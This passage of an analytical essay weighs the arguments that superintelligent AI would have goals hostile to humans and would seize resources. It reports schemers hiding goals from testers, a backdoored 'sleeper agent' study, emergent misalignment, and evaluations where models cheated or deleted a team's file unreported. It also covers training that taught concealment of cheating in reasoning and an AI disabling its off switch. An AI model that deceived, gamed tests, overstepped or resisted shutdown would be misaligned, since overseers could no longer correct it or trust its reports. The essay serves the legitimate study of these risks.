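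Neither argument shows that a bad goal is likely. At most, they show that one is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the name "orthogonality" encourages people to miss this distinction, because many readers take it to mean "uncorrelated". In one small poll by the post's author, 14 of 16 people said that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship, though a differently worded poll gave a different result. The post also notes that nearly all developers want AI that doesn't wipe out the world. If good goals turn out to be about as easy to produce as bad ones, most advanced systems will have good ones, which is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

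Bales and colleagues also stress that safety depends on the goals future systems actually have, which designers' intentions and training will constrain. The thesis therefore removes one reason for confidence, the idea that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it does not show how often training produces harmful ones.

### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the argument for extinction is invalid even if the orthogonality thesis is true. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. They think a machine would need general intelligence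 to escape human control, meaning human-like intelligence at a higher level, including the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which serves a goal without questioning it.

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful, since people reconsider their goals on ethical grounds. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the machine would be dangerous. A superhuman Go program has never threatened anyone, because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to think about its electricity supply and the people who might switch it off. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem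 and may give up a battle to win the war. A dangerous machine has to think like the general. They ask why such a machine could realise that it can't win at Go if somebody turns it off, but not that some things matter more than winning.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could consider both thoughts. But considering a thought doesn't mean concluding that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence will lead it to conclude that it isn't. It can also ask whether anything matters more than Go, but it needs some standard of what matters to answer. If its standard is the number of games it wins, it will conclude that nothing does. A paperclip maximiser that considers protecting ecosystems instead will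 ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and will nearly always keep its goal.

Given this reply, the charge of equivocation fails. Müller and Cannon's general decides which battles to fight without reconsidering which side she is on. She has the breadth of thought a dangerous machine would need, and uses all of it for an end she takes as given. Both premises can therefore use "intelligence" in the same sense, as the ability to work out how to achieve an end in almost any domain.

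But Müller and Cannon still have a serious claim, that anything able to think so broadly would in fact revise its ends. Häggström can't rule this out by definition. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise a worthier goal and switch to it, he answered that its goal would then never have been simply to maximise paperclips. He concedes that this is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal. Human evidence favours Müller and Cannon less than they suggest, though it doesn't settle the matter. Bales and colleagues point out that many people in history had general intelligence and threatened large parts of humanity without ever undergoing a moral transformation.

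An AI might also change its goal for strategic reasons. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maximiser that expects its programmers to switch it off. It can't win their trust with promises, so it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and lets them inspect the result. It does this because it will make more paperclips if it stays on. When it later becomes powerful enough to kill the programmers, it no longer wants to. This strategy works only if the programmers can at least partly observe the machine's goal. It also gives no protection against a machine that becomes far stronger than everyone else before it needs anyone's trust, which is the case Bostrom has in mind.

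### Goals that a machine has to work out

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligence would have to reason about its final goal to know what that goal is. Even "maximise paperclips" is vague. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper, or ordinary clips when there is no paper left and nobody to use them. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn the answers.

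It is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. To judge one version better than another, the machine needs a standard, and that standard then seems to be its real final goal. In Petersen's solution, the machine adjusts its goals and beliefs until they fit together coherently, without treating any of them as fixed. Coherence is substantial enough to guide its reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

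He then brings in ethics through the machine's relation to its own copies. Software can duplicate and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate successor, and a coherent plan has to account for the goals of both. Petersen argues that the machine must likewise see itself as its designers' successor and look to their purposes to fill in its own. The designers have similar links to everyone else, and he thinks ethical reasoning is plausibly just the work of finding coherence among everyone's goals. On his account, the machine ends up making useful paperclips for people who want them.

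The weakest step in the argument is the one from the system's successors back to its designers. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to care what its successors want, because they will determine how many paperclips exist later. Its designers' wishes don't affect that number once it is running and beyond their control. It could learn exactly what they intended and still not adopt that as its goal.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, distinguishes understanding morality from being motivated by it. A superintelligence might answer moral questions better than any philosopher. The orthogonality thesis requires only that it might not care about the answers, in which case it would have no reason to change its final goal to fit them. People sometimes revise their deepest goals, but Dung suggests that an AI's may come from a process separate from its reasoning. In reinforcement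 learning, for example, developers choose a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible, however pointless the reward is. He leaves open whether developers could produce all of a superintelligence's abilities with an arbitrary reward.

Petersen admits that his argument fails for goals simple enough to specify exactly, such as making clips of a given alloy, shape and size, and that with a machine that had such a goal "we would still be in serious trouble". Overall, he puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

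### What moral realism would have to add

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objectively right values whether or not its designers want it to. This argument depends mainly on the condition about moral agency. For realism to protect people, the AI has to discover the moral truth and be moved to act on it, and that truth has to favour human survival. Häggström calls realism combined with the first two requirements the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

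Greater intelligence would presumably help a system discover ethical truths, but it might not be enough. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that even people who reflected on ethics with superintelligent advisers would probably not all reach the same view. Small differences in their starting points could grow into large disagreements as they reflected further. There would be even less reason to expect a machine that didn't start from human values to reach the same conclusions as people.

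Motivation is a harder problem. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41 per cent towards internalism, so the share who favour both could be as low as 7 per cent. Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't show that a superintelligence would act morally, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists can accept that an ethics professor might teach the subject superbly and have no motivation to behave well. They would deny that she sincerely means what she says about right and wrong. Similarly, if a superintelligence declared that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, internalism would imply only that its declaration was not a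 real moral judgement.

A machine that discovered the moral truth and acted on it might still cause human extinction. Häggström cites a case from Bostrom's book in which the truth is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering count. The AI would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per kilogram and second. Human brains are very inefficient by that measure, so everyone would die. Dung answers that people probably ought not to resist in such cases, but they would still go extinct.

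### A machine that understands every objection

Imagine a machine that can predict what any person would say against turning people into paperclips, explain why they find their arguments convincing, and supply better ones, but still turns people into paperclips. Miller and colleagues put the reader in the position of a victim with one last chance to speak. It might help to point out an error in the machine's arithmetic or prove that sparing her would lead to more paperclips, but it is difficult to think of anything else that would.

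Some people would deny that a machine indifferent to morality was really intelligent, or that it understood the objections to its goal. Yudkowsky replies that redefining a word doesn't change what the machine can do. To cast doubt on whether such a machine is possible, a critic has to show that indifference to morality would make it worse at predicting, planning or building things.

There is some evidence that intelligence and moral sensitivity are connected. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that learning about moral features of the world and about everything else may depend on each other. If so, a superintelligence without moral sensitivity could be difficult to build. But this evidence comes from only one kind of mind, the human brain, and Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be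 moral.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be true of everything that evolved. But the values it ties to intelligence are the organism's own needs, and a machine whose only goal was to meet its own needs could be as dangerous to people as one whose only goal was to make paperclips.

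## Which goals training is likely to produce

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing goals into it. They start with a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and repeatedly change the numbers so that the network's outputs score better. The score may depend on how well it predicts text, how well it completes tasks or how much people like its answers. Any goals the finished system has are a by-product of this process, and nobody can yet identify them by examining the numbers. *The Problem* therefore calls such systems "grown" rather than designed. It presents the case for expecting extinction made by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

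The goal premise requires that training have a real chance of producing a powerful system whose goals leave people out. The orthogonality thesis is not enough to support this, because it implies only that a worthless goal is possible. The imprecision of training is not enough either, because imprecise training could also produce a system whose goals are wrong only in small, harmless ways.

### How training can go wrong

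Reward misspecification is one way training can produce goals that developers didn't intend. Developers can't write down everything they care about, so they reward something measurable that usually goes along with it. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that lost points for every unwatered tomato it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another system was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was when the system let go. It stood the red brick on end and released it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives every living person tumours because this is the quickest way to run trials.

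In goal misgeneralisation, the reward may be correct, but the training cases don't distinguish the intended goal from another. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. In a setting with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. More training on the original cases would not have fixed this if both goals earned full reward there.

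MIRI calls the problem of choosing the right target "outer alignment" and the problem of getting any chosen target into the system "inner alignment". It considers inner alignment the more basic problem, and thinks developers are a long way from being able to make a system pursue even a badly chosen target.

In Bostrom's treacherous turn, a system that already has an unintended goal hides it until nobody can stop the system. A system that knows it is in training has an extra reason to hide its goal, because developers would train the goal away if they noticed it. Researchers call a system that hides its goal for this reason a schemer. A competent schemer is harder to detect than a system that misbehaves openly, because it behaves just like a system with good goals.

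Danaher therefore worries that passing a safety test is no evidence of good goals. MIRI compares testing an AI in a toy environment to trying to find out whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. It adds that developers who reject systems whose thoughts look dangerous may only make such thoughts harder to detect.

A treacherous turn requires more than the other two failures. The system needs a goal that reaches beyond the end of its training, an accurate picture of its own situation, and the skill to keep hiding that goal. MIRI cites Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which a model that had received secret instructions in training kept them secret during evaluations. Because the researchers had put the instructions there themselves, the experiment shows that a model can hide something from its testers, but not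 how often ordinary training produces a model with goals it would hide.

Thorstad accepts that some misspecification and misgeneralisation will occur and escape detection. But he objects that none of the known examples comes close to a system that would disempower humanity to pursue its goal, and many of them involve very simple agents. A system that has learned from text on nearly every subject can explain why hoarding keys, as one of those agents did, is a mistake. He expects the room for bad misgeneralisation to shrink as systems grow more capable and meet more varied situations in training, much as it does in people.

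### Counting the possible goals

MIRI has a shorter argument that imprecise training leads to a deadly result. Most possible goals would be very bad for people, so most of the "lottery tickets" humanity could draw are losing ones. Not knowing what the goal will be doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as not knowing whether a lottery ticket will win doesn't make its chance of winning 50 per cent.

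Carlsmith sets out a version of this argument about schemers. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to perform well in training. In this sense, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the systems that do well in training, so, other things being equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer.

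Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. Consider a network that is learning to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

In one experiment, the training set contained 992 addition problems. About 10^430,096,561 assignments of answers get every training problem right, and practically all of them are wrong about nearly every other problem. Networks do learn to add, although anyone who counted these possibilities would predict that the network would only memorise its 992 answers.

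Belrose and Pope also describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on all other data. These networks scored almost perfectly on the training data but below 53 per cent on new data, where guessing would have scored 50. Many had settings close to those of the network that ordinary training had found, which scored 98.5 per cent on new data. So ordinary training misses bad networks even though many are nearby.

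According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake is the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The answer it gives depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. This probability is undefined until one specifies how to pick the chord. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle.

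Counting goals requires a rule for how much weight each goal gets. A common choice is to halve a goal's weight for every extra bit it takes to describe. If concern for people takes 20 bits more to describe than calculating pi, it gets about a millionth of the weight. This resembles Bostrom's remark that the pi machine is easier to build, and it makes sense if a programmer has to write the goal out from scratch. But a network that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing has some internal representation of kindness and harm, and pointing to those might take no more bits than pointing to pi. The same rule can therefore give a goal different weights depending on the language used to describe it.

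One commenter on the LessWrong post replies that friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any sensible measure, unless the measure has a lot of very specific information built into it. The post's author answers that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet legs are common because natural selection favours them. Training also puts a lot of specific information about people into a network, but we can't tell from the count whether that information shapes the network's goals or only its knowledge.

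Carlsmith himself makes a weaker claim than the strict count. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and no strong reason to think that training avoids them, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes can sensibly guess a Chinese restaurant, even after learning that Bob recently played golf in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses. Belrose and Pope think this looser argument fails too, because an equally loose argument would have wrongly predicted that networks merely memorise their training data.

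The parody does defeat the strict count. But the evidence behind it is about how networks handle new problems that resemble their training problems, and a schemer would handle those well too. Generalisation is therefore weak evidence that networks don't scheme, and Belrose and Pope go too far when they conclude that without the indifference principle there is "very little reason left to worry". They have a stronger argument about training itself. They point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle sign that it could now escape. Carlsmith answers that a schemer pursues the same goal before and after that sign. Either side could be right, but this dispute is at least about what training does.

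### Whether trained systems have goals at all

Belrose and Pope object more fundamentally that the counting argument treats a goal as a separate part of the machine. They think a trained network is a collection of habits that different situations trigger, and that a "goal" is people's shorthand for the resulting behaviour. They describe a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the system searches through many more plans, it finds one that happens to fool the second program, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate. It doesn't start blackmailing the hospital into cancelling surgery.

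In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) arranges systems on a scale by how single-mindedly they pursue a goal. The scale runs from an ordinary thermostat, through one that also controls the windows, to one that buys research, influences the local culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees. Only systems towards the far end are single-minded enough to make a bad goal deadly. Grace doubts that customers want such systems, since employers generally prefer staff who follow predictable rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

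MIRI still expects superintelligence to be near the far end. To finish a long task in an unpredictable world, a system has to keep pursuing its target despite obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish keeps playing to win. This is a good reason to expect persistent systems, because persistence makes an agent worth paying for, but a weaker reason to expect a system that cares about one outcome and nothing else. A surveyor can persist through rain and broken equipment without being willing to demolish houses that block the view.

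### The analogy with evolution

Human beings are MIRI's main example of training that went wrong. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors on one simple target, passing on their genes, but people don't have that target as their goal. They want things that used to go along with it, such as sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition before foods like doughnuts existed. MIRI argues that if even a precise and simple target produced goals that only loosely tracked it, developers shouldn't expect their systems to adopt the goals they train for. It adds that gradient descent, like evolution, finds simple solutions that barely work and then builds on them.

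*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, objects that they offer this analogy instead of evidence for their central claim, that AI trained by present methods will have alien preferences. That is a little harsh, since an analogy with a real case is some evidence. But it is only one case, and how strong the evidence is depends on how similar the two processes are.

Belrose and Pope think that people who use the evolution analogy misunderstand the task. In their view, evolution and gradient descent only have to produce something that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet, not instil exactly the right inner goal. By that standard, evolution did well for a long time, until people changed their surroundings. South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.78 children per woman in 2022, which is a failure in evolutionary terms. An AI that transformed the world would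 also face situations its developers had not trained it for.

Steven Byrnes, himself a pessimist about AI, points out another weakness of the analogy in the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes 2026). Evolution could not build a drive to have many grandchildren into a brain, so it produced hunger, lust and love instead. Developers are better placed because their systems already have a usable concept of human welfare. They can also watch a system fail, write new training cases aimed at the failure and try again, none of which evolution could do.

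Even if the analogy is accepted, it is better evidence that an AI's goals will be unintended than that they will leave people out. Human desires drifted away from genetic fitness, but most people still want things that tend to serve it, such as food, sex and healthy children. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful to people might end up wanting something odd that still involved them, such as approval or pleasant conversation. That could turn out very badly, but it wouldn't be the indifference to people that Bostrom's argument requires.

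### Whether human text produces human values

The most hopeful view of training is that AI systems pick up human values from human writing. Thorstad takes up Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini's point that language models are much less likely to exploit a badly worded request, because they have a consistently good grasp of morality. A machine with a hand-coded goal might follow it to the letter, even if that meant giving people tumours. Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everybody with tumours, it refused and explained that the purpose was to save lives and end suffering.

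Grace makes a similar point about Yudkowsky's claim that human value is "fragile". Yudkowsky argued that if an AI's values lacked a single component, such as boredom, the future it rated best might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that a human face is fragile in the same way, since it looks terrible without a nose, yet an image generator trained on photographs hardly ever leaves out the nose. A person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A system that learned values from examples would more probably get everything slightly wrong, and people's values differ slightly from one another's anyway. Grace makes a large exception for a system that only pretended to have learned the values, which could have practically any goal.

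In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter apply this idea to extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, which training to imitate humans strongly discourages. One commenter objects that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so there is no record of what people would do with the opportunity. This is a fair objection to the point about control, but it does little to weaken the point about extinction, since few tyrants have wanted everyone else dead.

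Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to systems that learn by imitation. They think agents could well cause extinction if they are trained by reinforcement to plan over the long term and to be as competent as possible instead of as human as possible. Developers of today's leading models use both methods, pretraining a model on human text and then applying a growing amount of reinforcement learning.

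MIRI replies that an AI can answer an ethics test as its developers would like without having human values. A tiger trained not to eat you has learned to associate certain behaviour with certain results, but it still doesn't share your wish to survive. Thorstad's cancer question is such an ethics test. It shows what GPT-4o writes when asked whether it would do something monstrous, and a schemer would write the same thing.

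Tests in which models have to do something are more informative. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its evaluations of AI models, which it defined as going outside the permitted scope of a task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited. It did not specifically prompt any of the models to cheat. An automated monitor read the full record of each model's reasoning and actions, and because it could miss cases, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all the models attempted to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about the forbidden actions and then carried them out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Both could have correctly answered questions about the rules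 they broke. But breaking the rules of a hacking exercise does not show that a model would be willing to kill people, since many decent people cheat at games.

### The "ruthless sociopath" argument

Byrnes concedes that today's language models are not ruthless, but he expects a superintelligence to be ruthless unless somebody finds a new technique to prevent it. A system that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. He thinks there are only two realistic explanations. One is imitation, in which the system does what a skilled human would do and isn't ruthless because most humans aren't. The other is consequentialism, meaning that the system has certain outcomes as goals and searches for whatever actions would bring them about.

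Byrnes thinks this kind of search turns harmless aims into dangerous ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes "maximise the chance that the human is happy", and one way to do that is to drug the human by force. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He says that people who built reinforcement learning agents before language models became dominant will recognise the pattern.

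He then argues that imitation can't produce a superintelligence. He imagines millions of AIs sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, where they develop whole new sciences, as humans have since the Stone Age. They couldn't have learned from human text which of their new ideas were worth keeping, so they would have needed some other standard of success. As they learned more from that standard, the influence of the human text would have faded. Byrnes doubted in February 2026 that language models could ever do this and expected a different kind of AI to manage it. His argument doesn't depend on that prediction, because he thinks a language model modified to do it would also become ruthless.

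One commenter on the post thinks it more likely than not that developers could train a good character into a capable model and maintain it through later training, making the model resemble a brilliant scientist who never does anything very dangerous. Byrnes answers that such training works because, in human writing, people who promise to be honest usually go on to be honest. The further a system drifts from human writing, the less reason to expect the promise to have any effect. Developers could instead have a second, unchanging AI judge the system's conduct, but he expects a strong enough learner to find ways to fool the judge.

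Byrnes has identified a real gap in the optimists' case, which rests mostly on systems that have stayed close to human text, but his own case has gaps too. When a commenter asked why there should be only two explanations for impressive feats, he replied that he would probably have heard of any other plausible route to superintelligence. Also, a system can use a standard to select ideas without that standard replacing its other motives. A mathematician can spend forty years keeping only valid proofs and still love her children. Byrnes answers that humans separate what they believe from what they want in a way that language models do not. If so, training that seems to be about a skill could change a model's whole character.

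### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues found an effect of this sort in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with code that contains security holes, without mentioning them. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, and about 20 per cent of its answers to a selected set of these were misaligned. It wrote, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. In a control experiment, the code was equally insecure but the user had requested it for a computer security class, and the effect almost disappeared.

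The result is a reason to doubt that a model's good character will survive further training, since a few thousand examples about something else were enough to damage it. But the result doesn't look much like a random draw from all possible goals. The control experiment suggests that the model learned less from the code itself than from what writing it in secret implied about the writer. The model came to resemble a malicious villain, a recognisable human type, rather than a machine indifferent to people. The experiment also didn't show that the model had a stable goal, since most of its answers remained normal and it only answered questions.

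Cheating in training may have a similar effect. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. A small fault in the reward could therefore lead to worse behaviour than the cheating it encourages, so it is important to know how often current models cheat.

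### How often agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. A model cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, the task was to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. An agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

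Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The highest rates were 50.9 per cent, for Grok 4.7, and 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, so training capable agents doesn't inevitably make them cheat often. This counts against the more fatalistic versions of the goal premise. The deleted file slightly supports the premise, because the other team's needs didn't affect what the agent did even though it had no grudge against them. This is a very small example of the indifference Bostrom describes. However, carelessness in one task is not a final goal, and the same agent might have protected the file if its instructions had mentioned the other team.

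*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the claim in its title, that small-scale cheating is a warning about higher-stakes situations. This is plausible, but it is much less safe to infer honesty in large matters from honesty in small ones. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't have trained their models on them, but a model could still recognise that it was being tested. A rate of 0.8 per cent is what one would expect from either a trustworthy agent or a schemer.

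### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Since behaviour can't separate the two, researchers also read the reasoning that models write out before they act. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains a warning about this method. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released Google model, a penalty for cheating was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words about cheating in its reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of cheats also rose by 26 per cent, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, the model went on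 mentioning its cheats about as often as before.

Training penalized the model for mentioning a cheat, and gradient descent reduced the penalty by teaching it to conceal the cheat. There is no sign that the model was a schemer with a secret plan. That makes the result more worrying in one respect, because it means concealment doesn't require a hidden goal, or even much intelligence. An ordinary mistake in the training set-up can make a model's reasoning less honest, depriving developers of some of the evidence they would need to detect a real schemer.

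Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Not penalising the reasoning removes one incentive for concealment, but the reasoning may still be incomplete. Cheng notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for that ability did not exist yet.

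## Whether most goals lead to unlimited resource acquisition

Nobody yet knows which goals a superintelligence would have. The acquisition premise, that it would probably have reason to gather resources without limit, is meant to make this uncertainty matter less. If nearly every goal gives a machine a reason to take whatever it can reach, a machine that aims to make paperclips is as dangerous as one that aims to calculate decimals of pi, and people can know that a machine is dangerous without knowing which goal it has.

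The idea that most goals lead to unlimited resource acquisition comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) considers a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It can't win games if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries. Money would pay for chess books and tutors, and more computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to rob banks and break into computers. Omohundro lists trade, theft and murder as ways to get resources, but nothing in the robot's goal makes it prefer trade.

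*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk, names four resources that help with almost any goal: space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy available to do work. A paperclip maker has obvious uses for these. A machine that is trying to prove a theorem has no use for metal as such, but the right approach and the length of the proof are unknown at the start. With twice as many computers it can explore twice as many approaches, and computers are made of matter and run on energy. Two machines with unrelated goals can therefore end up competing for the same power station. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but they become rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy.

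Bostrom turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, that many agents will pursue certain things because they would help with a wide range of final goals. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns because of what happens if they don't, not because they have an urge to, and the AI he describes would gather resources for the same kind of reason.

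Whether an agent would acquire resources without limit depends on how much effort and material expansion requires. Bostrom imagines a spacecraft that can mine and build copies of itself. One successful launch could then start the colonisation of much of the observable universe, so it would be worthwhile even if the extra resources were only slightly useful. He accepts that without such technology, expansion may take more resources than it yields.

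### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom infers what an agent would do from what would help it. Thorstad thinks this inference needs an argument, and he distinguishes three claims.

1. Goal realisation: some things, such as power and money, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

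Thorstad's bank robbery example shows how much these claims differ. He pursues money, since he hopes to receive his salary every month, but his other values keep him from robbing a bank. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

Extinction requires catastrophic goal pursuit. An AI that asked its owners for a bigger computing budget would be pursuing resources without killing anyone. People would die only if it went on to take the farmland and energy that keep them alive. Even catastrophic goal pursuit, as Thorstad defines it, could disempower humanity without causing extinction.

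Thorstad's objection is strongest against arguments that derive the danger from instrumental convergence alone. Bostrom combines it with the goal premise, and an AI that gives no weight to people would have none of the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. But the claim that almost any goal is dangerous then applies only to a machine that cares about nothing else, so the acquisition premise can't make up for doubts about the goal premise. Even such a machine would seek unlimited resources only if more resources would always serve its goal.

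### Goals with limits

The paperclip maximiser's goal has no limit, because the trillionth paperclip is worth as much to it as the first. It would also accept a tiny chance of success if the payoff were large enough. Suppose it has one factory and can risk it for a one-in-a-million chance of gaining a billion factories. It would take the gamble, because the average gain is a thousand factories.

If an AI's goal has diminishing returns, each extra paperclip is worth less to it than the one before. The AI always has some reason to acquire more, but it becomes much more cautious. Suppose it already has 99 per cent of the satisfaction its goal could ever give it. If a bid for world power would gain it the last 1 per cent by succeeding and lose it everything by failing, the bid is worth making only when the chance of success is above 99 per cent. Diminishing returns therefore protect people well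 from an AI that might lose, but very little from one that already has a decisive strategic advantage.

An AI whose goals concern only one region of space could still have reason to acquire resources far beyond it. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still have a reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, because it could use the material to defend the planet and to build computers that work out how to run the planet better.

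A deadline limits resource acquisition more effectively. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. A mine takes years to yield a return, so an AI whose goal expires tonight has no reason to dig one. The AI may still have a reason to resist being switched off. An article in Scientific American describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has an incentive to disable its own off switch because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. That incentive disappears when the coffee arrives, though a lot could go wrong before then if the robot were powerful enough.

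Impatience, unlike a deadline, need not stop an agent from expanding. Bostrom considers an agent that values everything less the further off it is, by a fixed percentage each year. Resources it will gain in a hundred million years are worth almost nothing to it now, but so are the resources it would use to launch a probe at that date. Both lose value at the same rate, so the agent keeps launching probes.

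### Exactly one million paperclips

The most natural way to make a goal safe is to give it an end point. A machine whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips seems to have nothing left to do once it has made them.

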